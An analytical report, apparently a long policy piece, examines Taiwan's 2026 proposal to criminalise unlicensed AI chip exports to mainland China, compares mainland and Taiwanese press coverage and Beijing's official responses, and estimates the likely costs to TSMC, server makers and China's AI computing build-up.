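Other Taiwanese coverage was available by that evening. The DPP-leaning Liberty Times had published an article that morning explaining the plan through past cases. TechNews' *台灣研議管制銷往中國 AI 晶片出口！台積電 ADR 盤中一度重挫 4.96％* (2026) described the plan's purpose as fighting smuggling and warned that Beijing might condemn the plan.

On 12 June, two days after the Global Times article, TechNews published a commentary whose headline said that the government no longer let the prospect of Chinese economic coercion influence its decisions on chip controls. It opened by citing the Pentagon's updated list of Chinese military companies, which covered 80 parent companies and 188 entities in China, as a sign that Washington was still tightening its controls after the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Taiwanese commentators were divided, but the Global Times had reported only the doubts.

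### What the reporters left out of Bloomberg's story

The first sentence of the Global Times article follows Bloomberg's almost word for word as far as the phrase "to further align with US measures". Bloomberg's sentence, as reprinted in the Taipei Times, goes on to call the plan "an effort to address semiconductor smuggling". The Global Times omits this description and does not mention smuggling anywhere in the article.

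The Global Times also left out the existing American ban on unlicensed sales. Without that fact, Taiwan seems to be closing an open trade. The omission matters for Li's prediction because Taiwan's ban could end only business that was still lawful.

The Global Times also left out that unauthorised exports would become a crime. It did not mention the three people detained in May or Washington's military reasons for its own controls.

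The details the Global Times kept were accurate, including the link with the trade talks, the likely threshold for processing power and Taipei's indecision about how far to follow Washington. But it gave an American motive for the plan and no Taiwanese one.

The Global Times had grounds for citing an American motive. Bloomberg mentioned it in its headline, and Taiwan had promised in the February trade agreement to align its controls with Washington's. The Global Times also left out details that would have helped its case, such as Bloomberg's remark that Taipei was managing "pressure from American officials on multiple fronts". Some of the omissions may therefore be due to haste or lack of space, but neither is a good explanation for cutting the purpose from Bloomberg's first sentence.

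The article is also imprecise about the events of 2025. It describes Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC as a ban, although companies could still apply for permits. The next paragraph mentions the Commerce Ministry's action against eight Taiwanese entities a month after the listing. The Global Times does not claim that the listing caused this action, but a reader could easily assume so from the order.

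### Ruan Jiaqi's article of the same day

A Chinese-language article by Ruan Jiaqi, also dated 10 June, is harsher but much more informative about the plan. 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, carried it under the title *向美递投名状！* (roughly, "Handing America a certificate of loyalty!"). The site does not name the original publication, but Ruan evidently writes from the mainland's side, referring to "our Commerce Ministry".

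Ruan calls the DPP Washington's willing henchmen, but also reports the smuggling, the American restrictions of 2022 and the gap in Taiwanese law that the plan would close, all of which the Global Times left out. Ruan's article also includes the economics ministry's reply to Bloomberg. A writer on the mainland's side could evidently attack the plan and still mention smuggling, so the Global Times seems more likely to have left it out by choice than because of a general rule of mainland coverage.

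Ruan was less careful in reporting what others had said. Ruan cited unnamed Taiwanese media, apparently the same cnyes passage, as saying that further restrictions would hit Taiwanese companies and severely damage Taiwan's central place in the AI supply chain. The Global Times reported cnyes as saying only that restrictions "could impact" business.

Ruan also credits Bloomberg with a warning that following Washington would leave Taiwan's chip industry isolated in the Asia-Pacific. The Taipei Times reprint contains no such warning, though it may have been in a longer version of the story. The examples that follow in Ruan's article support a more modest point:

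- Malaysia, which Washington has long accused of being a transit point for Nvidia chips on their way to China, agreed in 2025 to follow US controls on AI processors as part of a trade agreement. It had not issued detailed rules by June 2026, and its trade minister had recently questioned the agreement.
- Singapore did not plan any special controls on AI chips. It relied on its existing laws and reminded companies to respect the American rules.

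These examples suggest that Taiwan would go further than some of its neighbours. Its server makers could lose buyers to suppliers in Malaysia or Singapore. But US rules apply to those suppliers too, and a stricter law does not by itself cut an industry off from the region.

At the Taiwan Affairs Office's briefing on 17 June, a reporter told Chen Binhua that "public opinion on the island" saw the plan as a certificate of loyalty and believed it would isolate Taiwan's chip industry, according to the account 大河网 reprinted. The Chinese wording about isolation is very close to Ruan's, but Ruan had attributed the warning to Bloomberg. The phrase "certificate of loyalty" had appeared a week earlier in Ruan's headline and in the words of the Global Times' mainland expert.

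The reporter's question is weak evidence of what Taiwanese people thought, because the reporter named nobody and both ideas were already circulating in coverage sympathetic to Beijing. People in Taiwan may also have said both things, since the island's opposition often accuses the DPP of giving in to Washington.

Ruan also overstates the connection between chips and the 2025 sanctions. According to Ruan, the Commerce Ministry put the eight Taiwanese entities on its control list "immediately" after Taiwan listed the mainland companies. Ruan gives the ministry's official reason later in the article, but then quotes Chen as responding at the time that technological blockades could not stop mainland innovation. Zhu Fenglian had made that argument about Huawei and SMIC two weeks before the ministry acted. Either Chen repeated it in July or Ruan attached it to the wrong person and event.

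### What the article can show about official policy

The Global Times quoted no official on the new plan. The official actions and statements in its article date from 2025 and concern Huawei, SMIC and the eight entities. Its report of 25 June 2025, which Fudan University reposted, quoted new remarks from Zhu and an academic, Xin Qiang, who directs Fudan's Taiwan Studies Center. In June 2026 the reporters relied on experts, probably because no spokesperson had commented yet.

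Those experts anticipated much of what Chen said a week later. Li had predicted that a ban would hollow out Taiwan's "core competitiveness", and Chen said, in Xinhua's English wording, that it would speed up the loss of the island's "core industrial advantages". Both also said that the mainland's technology was advancing regardless. Beijing's spokespeople had used these arguments for a year, and anyone who followed their briefings could have put them together, so the similarity does not show that officials had briefed the newspaper or Li.

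The differences are more useful for working out Beijing's position. Chen did not predict a catastrophe or repeat the questioner's phrase "certificate of loyalty". Chen accused Taipei of abusing the law to disrupt cross-strait supply chains, an objection the Global Times could hardly have raised after leaving out the plan to prosecute sellers. Chen ended by inviting Taiwanese businesses to the mainland, while the article only warned them.

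Nobody in the Global Times article called for sanctions or predicted them. The article mentions the 2025 ban on dual-use exports, which could hint that Beijing might act again or could simply be background to a story about export controls. It names no official considering a new measure and no company that one might target, so it is not evidence that retaliation was coming.

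## The Taiwan Affairs Office's statement of 17 June 2026

Chen Binhua answered one question about the plan at the Taiwan Affairs Office's briefing on the morning of 17 June. The China News Service account that 大河网 reprinted and Huanqiu's transcript give the exchange with the same words and quotation marks, so both outlets probably worked from an official text. Both versions were online by 11:18 am. Xinhua's English report, published at 8:04 pm, differs from the Chinese in several places.

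### The question and Chen's answer

The reporter, who is unnamed in both transcripts, cited Bloomberg's report that the DPP authorities were considering strict controls on AI chip sales to the mainland and wanted to make unauthorised exports a crime. The reporter added that the view in Taiwan was that the plan was Lai's "certificate of loyalty" to the United States and would isolate the island's chip industry. Neither the reporter nor Chen mentioned smuggling or Washington's existing ban on such sales.

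Chen began by saying that, "if the report is true", it would "further" confirm Beijing's existing belief that the DPP had become frenzied in its efforts to separate the two sides' industries. The condition covered only the facts about the plan, and the Chinese text has no condition after that first sentence.

Chen said the plan's motive was *yi Mei mou du*, "relying on the US to seek independence". A colleague, Peng Qing'en, had used nearly the same phrase on 21 January, when a reporter asked about Lai's hopes for TSMC in Arizona. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, the office said then that Lai would "stop at nothing", even destroying the roots of Taiwan's industry. Chen offered no evidence for this motive, and Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States and its own security worries explain the plan without it.

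Chen then accused Taipei of abusing *sifa* to damage cross-strait supply chains. *Sifa* means the administration of justice, including prosecutors and courts, so Chen was probably objecting to the proposed criminal penalties. Chen may also have been thinking of the three people whom prosecutors detained in May. Chen did not explain why such prosecutions would be abusive if Taiwan changed its law first.

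Chen said the practice also went against the laws of the market economy, but cited no trade agreement or WTO rule that Taiwan would break. Beijing also restricts exports for security reasons, and Chen's objection would apply to those controls too. On 9 June, for example, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian defended a Chinese ban on selling dual-use items to Japan's military, or to anyone else who might use them to strengthen it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026*, 2026).

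Chen then predicted that the DPP would be lifting a rock only to drop it on its own feet, because the controls would limit the chip industry's growth and make Taiwan lose its core industrial advantages faster. "Faster" implies that the loss had already begun, as the Taiwan Affairs Office had been saying about TSMC's American factories. Chen gave no figures or dates and named no company.

More than half of the answer was about the mainland. Chen said that it kept making breakthroughs in chips and AI, but gave no concrete example from chips, only these two:

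- Chinese AI models "lead the global open-source ecosystem". This has a real basis, since the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, though they are some months behind the leading American ones.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals, had moved from laboratory theory to their first clinical uses.

Neither example shows that the mainland can make the processors that Taiwan was thinking of withholding.

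Chen ended by welcoming Taiwanese companies to the mainland, where they could "embrace the certainty of development" in a stable and open environment.

Chen announced no countermeasure and did not use the stock phrases with which Chinese spokespeople keep that option open. Zhu Fenglian had promised unspecified measures in June 2025, after Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC. Lin said twice in the week of Bloomberg's report that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its interests. The 9 June remark was about an American list of companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, that Washington says help China's military. The 10 June remark was about possible European sanctions, according to the Foreign Ministry's transcript. Taiwan had not yet adopted its plan, but that does not fully explain why Chen left the phrase out, because the European sanctions were also only a proposal.

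### How Xinhua's English version differs

| Chinese answer, translated closely | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|
| The DPP authorities have become *sangxin bingkuang* (frenzied, deranged) in pushing the two sides' industries to decouple | They are "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" |
| They are "relying on the US to seek independence" | They want US support for a "secessionist agenda" |
| Abusing the administration of justice to damage supply chains | "attempting to abuse judicial measures" |
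| Lifting a rock only to drop it on their own feet | No proverb; such actions would "ultimately damage Taiwan's own semiconductor sector" |
| Breakthroughs in chips and AI, with open-source models and brain-computer interfaces as examples | Breakthroughs in "chip manufacturing, AI and other advanced technologies", without the examples |

The tone changes most in the first row. *Sangxin bingkuang* (丧心病狂) literally describes someone who has lost their heart or mind and is sick with madness. It suggests that a government has lost its reason or its conscience, while calling it reckless criticises its judgement.

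Xinhua may have wanted foreign readers to see a calmer Beijing. It could have kept the stronger word, since official translators do not always soften insults. In the Foreign Ministry's English transcript from June 2025, for example, Guo Jiakun accuses the DPP of "kneeling".

The differences could also have more ordinary explanations. Four-character idioms are common in Chinese political speech and can sound unhinged when translated literally, so an editor might tone one down without being told to. Xinhua was also writing a short news report, and it cut harmless material, such as the brain-computer interfaces, along with the proverb. It kept the proverb's meaning and the charge of secessionism, which foreign governments would notice more than an insult. We can't tell from a single article which explanation is right. Neither version contains a threat, so the differences are not evidence that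 Beijing had separate policies for Taiwan and for foreigners.

The English report also treats the plan as hypothetical for longer than the Chinese does. It says that such actions "would" violate market principles, where Chen's Chinese says that they do. But its opening sentence says that Chen criticised the DPP for pushing decoupling, with no "if", so someone who read no further could easily have thought that Taiwan had already acted. CGTN, the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, ran the same sentence.

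ETtoday, a Chinese-language news site in Taiwan, put *sangxin bingkuang* in its headline at 10:57 am and gave nearly the whole answer, including the proverb and the invitation. It omitted the reporter's claim about Taiwanese opinion and added Bloomberg's explanation that Taiwan wanted more legal tools against the diversion of AI servers to China. Unlike ETtoday, Xinhua's English coverage included neither Chen's harshest words nor the purpose of the plan.

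### Where "certificate of loyalty" came from

The reporter attributed the term "certificate of loyalty" (投名状) to *daonei yulun*, opinion on the island. *Yulun* can mean published commentary as well as public opinion, so a few newspaper columns might justify the attribution, but the reporter cited none.

The traceable uses of the idiom, such as those in the Global Times and in Ruan Jiaqi's headline on 10 June, are from the mainland's side, though a Taiwanese critic of Lai could have used it independently. A similar expression dates back to at least 11 December 2024, when the Global Times ran a report on one of Zhu's briefings under a headline saying that the DPP was using TSMC as a "pledge of allegiance" to court the United States. Fudan University posted that report as *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries*, under the name of its Taiwan specialist, Xin (2024). "Pledge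 of allegiance" is probably another translation of the same Chinese words, but the headline does not show whether Zhu, a reporter or the newspaper chose them.

Reporters at these briefings often cite Taiwanese opinion without naming anyone. On 10 December 2025, one told Chen that "netizens in Taiwan" had called the DPP "hopeless" over American investment demands, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. On 1 April 2026, according to the same project's translation, another said that Taiwanese opinion favoured joining the mainland's robotics industry and that more and more people in Taiwan saw "embracing the mainland" as the only viable option, which is Beijing's own position. But the reporter who asked Peng about Arizona in January quoted Lai and requested a comment.

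A question like this lets a spokesperson respond to an accusation without making it. Chen could leave the phrase "certificate of loyalty" to the reporter, and the Chinese press would still report the exchange with the phrase included and attributed to a Taiwanese source.

### The Foreign and Commerce Ministries

In 2025, the Foreign Ministry responded first, when a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo about Huawei and SMIC. The ministry's published transcripts for 9, 10 and 11 June 2026 contain no question about Taiwan's plan, and Lin did not raise it.

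The 9 June briefing probably came too early for questions about the proposed chip ban. The ministry posted the transcript at 6:32 pm, while Taiwan's Central News Agency first reported the economics ministry's reply to Bloomberg at 8:20 that evening. Bloomberg's correspondent asked Lin two questions that day, about a floating structure in the South China Sea and rare-earth exports to Japan, and would probably have asked about the ban too if Bloomberg had already published the story.

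On 9 June, South Korea's Yonhap News Agency asked about three South Korean lawmakers who had discussed the semiconductor and AI industries with Taiwan's deputy foreign minister. Lin ignored the industries and objected to the meeting, saying that Taiwan was part of China and that Beijing had protested to Seoul. The answer shows that the ministry's main concern when Taiwan deals with other countries is China's claim to the island, but it was not a reaction to the chip plan.

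On 10 June, a day after the story broke, reporters asked about American strikes on Iran, Japan's defence plans and European sanctions. On 11 June they asked about the foreign minister's trip to Mongolia and a court verdict in Thailand, among other things, according to that day's transcript. The ministry's list of written remarks issued outside its briefings includes an 11 June announcement of sanctions against the Philippine defence secretary, but nothing about Taiwanese chips that week up to that date.

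These transcripts are good evidence that the ministry did not want to publicise a response in the first two days. They are weaker evidence that nobody asked, because the ministry has sometimes omitted awkward exchanges from them, as it did in 2023 with questions about the absence of Qin Gang, then foreign minister. If a reporter had asked, Lin might well have referred the question to the Taiwan Affairs Office.

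The Commerce Ministry's nearest statement came five days before Bloomberg's report. On 4 June its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said that the United States had abused export controls and harmed the stability of the global semiconductor supply chain, according to Bloomberg's *China Says US Harms Global Semiconductor Supply Chain Stability* (2026). The statement was about American policy, though the same complaint could apply to Taiwan's plan.

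Neither the Global Times on 10 June nor Chen on 17 June mentioned any new step or warning from the Commerce Ministry, though both would have had good reason to if there had been one.

### Reactions in Taiwan

On the morning that Chen accused Taipei of going too far, Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling DPP, called Taiwan's controls too weak. Legislators were questioning the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, during a budget review, and export controls came up because Supermicro, an American server maker, was under suspicion over Nvidia chips illegally sent to China, TechNews reported. Chung wanted the ministry to keep pace with the United States and Japan, control more goods and add criminal penalties.

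Kung told legislators that work on amending the law had begun. The reply was not directed at Chen, but it answers one of Chen's points. According to SET, Kung presented tighter controls as a way to protect both national security and the Taiwanese industrial competitiveness that Chen said they would destroy. Kung's argument presumably rests on Taiwanese companies' need to keep the trust of American suppliers and customers.

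Chen's criticism is unlikely to have surprised Taipei. Bloomberg's 9 June report, as printed in the Taipei Times, opened by saying that the plan risked "drawing a rebuke from Beijing". Taiwan's leaders had also already expressed discomfort about restricting a business that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). They could share Beijing's concern for the chip industry and still decide that the controls were worthwhile.

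The Kuomintang's position is harder to establish, but it matters because the DPP might need opposition votes to change the law. Kuomintang chair Cheng Li-wun was in California on 4 June, five days before the plan became public. Cheng told the head of Santa Clara County's governing board that Taiwan hoped to use its "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips helps protect the island, to build closer cooperation with the county, which is at the centre of Silicon Valley. Cheng also blamed the DPP for a looming electricity shortage, according to SET's report on the visit.

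These remarks show the Kuomintang's leader seeking closer technological ties with the United States, but not what the party thought of a ban on AI chip sales to China. It is therefore risky to assume that the party shared Chen's view just because it favours better relations with Beijing.

Taiwanese industry said little in public. The clearest comment, which the United Daily News attributed to unnamed insiders and the Global Times repeated, was that a ban would raise compliance costs. This complaint is much narrower than Chen's, since a server maker that has to check its customers more carefully pays for staff and delays but does not lose its engineers or factories as a result. The large server makers also had reasons to keep quiet. They rely on Nvidia for chips and on American cloud companies for orders, and Taipei was still deciding what they would have to check.

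## Whether the ban would do the damage Beijing predicted

Beijing's side predicted that the ban would be catastrophic for Taiwan's chip industry, would hollow it out, and would not hold back the mainland. Li Yong gave the strongest versions of these predictions in the Global Times, and Chen Binhua gave milder ones a week later.

Trade and revenue figures suggest that the cost to Taiwan would depend mostly on where it set the threshold for banned chips. Taiwan would lose few lawful sales if it copied Washington's limits, but a much lower threshold could be expensive.

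### The lawful sales at stake

| Product for a mainland customer | US rules for most of 2026 | What a Taiwanese ban would add |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips | Barred | Criminal penalties in Taiwan, but no loss of lawful sales |
| Nvidia's H200 | Case-by-case licences from January | Nothing if Taiwan accepted the US licences; otherwise the end of a modest lawful trade |
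| Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card | Allowed | Nothing at the US threshold; the end of a large lawful trade under a much lower one |
| Ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances | Mostly allowed | Nothing |

The H200 was the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia pays it only a fraction of the chip's selling price.

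A Taiwanese ban might not have affected this trade even while the trade lasted. The chips went through the United States on their way to China so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff on them. To stop them, Taiwan would have had to restrict shipments to the United States whose final customer was in China, blocking sales that the US government had approved and taxed. That seems unlikely, because Taiwan was planning the ban as part of a trade deal with Washington.

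The question hardly mattered by 17 November, when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not say why. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Li's case is stronger for the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards by October, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Actual sales could be lower, because some orders may not be delivered and large buyers rarely pay list price. Still, $35 billion is close to what TSMC earns from all its customers in a quarter, and a ban covering these cards would hurt the Taiwanese companies that presumably do much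 of the work of making them.

Nothing suggests that Taiwan wanted to go that far. Bloomberg's source expected a threshold like Washington's. By early November, the economics ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026).

### What TSMC could lose

The Global Times' one figure on the cost of a ban, that mainland clients provided 7% of TSMC's first-quarter revenue, can at least set a limit on the company's direct loss. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $35.90 billion for the quarter in *TSMC Reports First Quarter EPS of NT$22.08*. The sum is:

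$35.90 billion × 0.07 = about $2.5 billion

That is about NT$79 billion. At the same pace, sales to mainland customers would total about $10 billion a year.

The $2.5 billion covers every chip that TSMC made for those customers. TSMC would lose all of it only if Taiwan banned all chip sales to them, including chips for phones and cars. The direct loss would probably be close to zero, because TSMC already could not make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

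The 7% of revenue that TSMC attributes to China leaves out indirect sales, because TSMC sorts revenue by where its customers have their headquarters. What it earns from making an H200 that Nvidia sells to Alibaba, for example, counts as North American revenue. If a ban made Nvidia order fewer chips, TSMC would lose revenue that the 7% does not include.

The company's total revenue also covers far more than AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 61% of revenue in the first quarter, according to Monica Chen (2026) of the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes. That percentage doesn't apply to the $2.5 billion from the mainland, because US rules have removed most of the AI business there.

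TSMC's total revenue rose by 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026, even though mainland Chinese customers spent roughly half a billion dollars less than in the previous quarter. Those customers had provided 9% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The exact fall in their spending is uncertain because TSMC rounds the percentages it reports.

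TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). In six months, its quarterly revenue had grown by more than four times what it earned from the mainland in the first quarter. Losing every Chinese customer would have hurt the people who run its older production lines, which cannot simply switch to making AI chips, but it would not have been a catastrophe for the company.

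### Exports, server makers and compliance costs

Taiwan's trade with the mainland looks much larger in the export statistics. From January to October 2026, 23.8% of Taiwan's exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). That is about $180 billion of the $758.29 billion total.

This figure covers all goods, so Taiwan's chip exports to China and Hong Kong must be smaller, and its exports of powerful AI chips smaller still. Taiwan also counts exports by destination, whereas TSMC counts revenue by the buyer's country. If TSMC makes a phone chip for an American company and ships it to a factory in China, Taiwan records an export to China and TSMC records American revenue. This is one reason China takes almost a quarter of Taiwan's exports but provides only 7% of TSMC's revenue. A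 ban on AI chips would not cover that phone chip, so the $180 billion doesn't measure what Taiwan would risk.

AI server makers have more at stake than TSMC, according to the headline of TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected Taiwan's economy to grow by 12.34% in 2026, with the gains concentrated among suppliers to the AI industry. Taiwan relies so heavily on that industry that it has good reason to worry about anything that might disrupt it.

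But a company that could not sell a server to a Chinese buyer would usually have had another customer for it. In October Taiwan exported $47.60 billion of information, communication and audio-video products, the category that includes servers, up 72.9% from a year earlier. The United States bought more from Taiwan overall than mainland China and Hong Kong did.

Sales to Southeast Asia were growing even faster, rising by 90.8% in the year to May, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026). Some of this demand may come from Chinese companies, which use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A Taiwanese rule that covered only customers in mainland China would not affect those sales. If the rule also covered those customers' foreign subsidiaries, Taiwan's server makers would have more sales at risk.

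They might lose some of that business anyway. Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The article's summary quotes someone as saying that this "will definitely hurt business", referring to Nvidia's rule rather than Taiwan's proposed ban.

The United Daily News' insiders were right that compliance costs would rise. A manufacturer would have to check whether each server model exceeded the threshold, identify its end user, apply for a permit where necessary and keep records that could satisfy a prosecutor. US rules already require much of this work. The ban would mainly add a second authority and the possibility of prison, which might make cautious managers refuse even lawful orders. Small traders would be affected more than Foxconn because they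 have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and staff.

Doing nothing could also hurt Taiwan's industry. EconoTimes reported in November, while investigators were looking into Nvidia, that one industry source saw a six-month risk to Taiwan's supply chain if American scrutiny increased. The source may have exaggerated the risk, but a server maker that lost access to Nvidia's chips would lose far more than its sales to Chinese customers.

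Smugglers would be the clearest losers. One of AsiaOne's sources said that by the end of October a server with Blackwell chips was on offer in mainland China for more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million. Even if all of the roughly 50 servers in the Keelung case had been of that kind, which is a generous assumption, they would have been worth about $150 million at that price, less than 0.2% of Taiwan's exports in October. Much of the money would also have gone to middlemen outside Taiwan.

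### Whether Taiwan's chip industry is being hollowed out

The charge of hollowing out applies better to factories moving abroad than to an export ban, and there it has some basis. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2025 that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once it had finished its plants there. Chip generations are named in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer generations. TSMC had long kept its best technology in Taiwan, so 30% is a big change. The January 2026 investment memorandum also encourages moving production abroad.

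TSMC also planned to invest near the top of its $52 billion to $56 billion range in 2026, including on 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). This total is weak evidence for either side because it does not show how much of the money stays in Taiwan.

The location of TSMC's newest technology is better evidence, and so far it supports Taipei's position. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025 in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. At the time, its first Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips, which are two generations older. AlphaSense reported that the expansion of 2-nanometre production was large enough to reduce TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter of 2026, because new production lines are expensive to run until they become efficient.

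Export figures support the same conclusion. In October 2026 Taiwan exported $32.68 billion of electronic parts, the category that includes chips, 61.4% more than a year earlier. Higher prices account for some of the increase, but an industry already losing its base in Taiwan would struggle to export that much more from there.

Neither fact rules out a slower decline. Chip factories take years to build, so exports in 2026 mostly reflect decisions that companies made long before the memorandum. Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced production will probably fall as the Arizona plants open, while the amount it produces continues to rise. Taiwan was not losing its industry in 2026, but Beijing has a point if "hollowing out" means that the world will depend on Taiwan a little less, and many people in Taiwan share that worry.

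The ban would cause none of this. Chen said the export controls would make Taiwan lose its advantages *faster*, but that could happen only if they caused companies to move factories.

A ban with a low threshold could do the damage Beijing predicted. If Taiwan banned exports of servers that Washington still allowed, a Taiwanese company could assemble them in Malaysia and lawfully sell them to China from there, so it would have a reason to move the work. It would not have this reason if Taiwan's threshold matched the US one, because the American rules apply to the Malaysian factory too. Neither Li nor Chen made this argument, which is stronger than the ones they offered.

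### Whether bans hold back the mainland

Chinese companies have made progress since Washington imposed its controls in 2022. At an AI conference in July 2026, Huawei exhibited a machine that links 1,024 of its Ascend 950 chips to work as one computer. Another Chinese company, Sugon, presented a cluster of 100,000 chips that it said were all Chinese, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026). The open-source AI models that Chen cited are further evidence of progress. Li and Chen were right if they meant only that export bans do not stop progress.

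Beijing usually implies more than that. Zhu Fenglian said on 4 November that attempts at containment had never been able to "halt progress". Containment could still slow progress, and the evidence suggests that it does.

Huawei's machine can perform 1 EFLOPS, or a quintillion calculations a second, when it works with 8-bit numbers. That is a little under 1,000 trillion for each of its 1,024 chips. Nvidia rates the H200 at about twice that, so Huawei's machine does roughly the work of 500 H200s. Linking many weaker chips is a sensible workaround, but it takes more electricity and networking equipment. The comparison leaves out memory and software, which can matter as much as raw speed.

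Huawei's ability to build a machine for an exhibition doesn't show how many it can make. Demand seems to have exceeded supply in July. 董龙飞, a senior vice-president of the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads, told 杨 that computing power was scarce and compared it to cement during a railway boom. A chip seller has an interest in saying so, but prices support the claim. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier.

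AsiaOne reported that Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, and that the H200 was useful for training models, especially with Nvidia's software. It was not even Nvidia's newest processor. Companies would not pay triple for it if they had a good domestic substitute.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

The high price was partly Beijing's doing. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was reluctant to let them import many:

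- In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted them to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible.
- In August, Beijing was giving import licences case by case. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
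- By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, two anonymous sources said. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each in recent months.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all in the quarter to 25 October, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales would average only $4,000 a chip, whereas the server price a year earlier implies more than $30,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips at other times, or it had not yet recorded the sales, or the sources were wrong about the number.

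These limits support Beijing's claim in one way, because a government that feared falling hopelessly behind would hardly leave hundreds of thousands of useful chips in warehouses. Beijing seems to believe that Chinese chipmakers will improve faster if domestic companies have to buy from them, and it may be right. According to James's headline, homemade chips had already cornered the Chinese market. If Beijing is right, foreign bans would help China in the way its own import limits are meant to.

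But Beijing needed the limits because Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. It was accepting some harm now in return for more independence later. That is reasonable for a country that expects more export controls, but it is different from claiming that going without the chips does no harm.

Companies also kept using foreign hardware by ordering millions of the weaker RTX Pro cards, using data centres abroad and buying small quantities of H200s through intermediaries. Some of the mainland's progress under the bans therefore came from the technology that the bans were supposed to withhold.

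### What the official computing figure leaves out

Official figures put China's "intelligent computing power", its term for computing suited to AI, at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. 谢存 of the industry ministry announced the total (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). Six months earlier it was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua ended its report on Zhu's remarks with the September figure, which makes it look like proof that containment has failed.

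It cannot prove that, because the ministry did not say who made the chips. An Nvidia processor imported before the bans, or smuggled in afterwards, adds to the total just as a Huawei one does.

The announcement also omitted the precision of the calculations. Huawei's exhibition machine is rated at 1 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process but less exact. The national total would therefore equal about 2,600 of these machines if it was measured with 8-bit numbers, or about 1,300 if it was measured with 4-bit numbers.

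China may also not be using all of its computing capacity. The state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) said in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* that some AI computing centres were much busier than others, and that those built by local governments and state investors in particular could be of more use. In April 2026 the academy's *智能算力服务研究报告* added that mixed hardware, slow networks and poor matching of supply with demand were increasingly holding the industry back. So China could have idle machines in one province and a shortage of good ones in another, which would explain how capacity more than doubled while the price of an H200 server tripled.

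Even a perfect count would not show what China would have built without the bans, because capacity can grow by 146% and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### Whether Taiwan can suffer while China does not

Li predicted that the ban would be disastrous for Taiwan but do China no lasting harm. Both predictions could be right, but only if China was already spending a lot on Taiwan's AI chips and could buy chips nearly as good from other suppliers.

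If Taiwan's ban used the American threshold, Taiwan would lose little, and Li would be badly wrong about the damage to it. Mainland customers were spending little on these chips, since most of the sales the ban would stop were already illegal under US law and Nvidia had ended the licensed H200 trade by November. Li would be roughly right about the mainland, which might not lose much either, because the ban would close one smuggling route among several and Chinese companies could still use chips abroad.

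The better China's own chips become, the less a ban would cost Taiwan in the long run, so Beijing's confidence in its chip industry weakens its prediction of a catastrophe. If Huawei's processors soon match Nvidia's, mainland companies will buy fewer foreign ones, with Beijing's encouragement, whether or not Taiwan bans their export. Taiwan would then be giving up sales that it was about to lose anyway.

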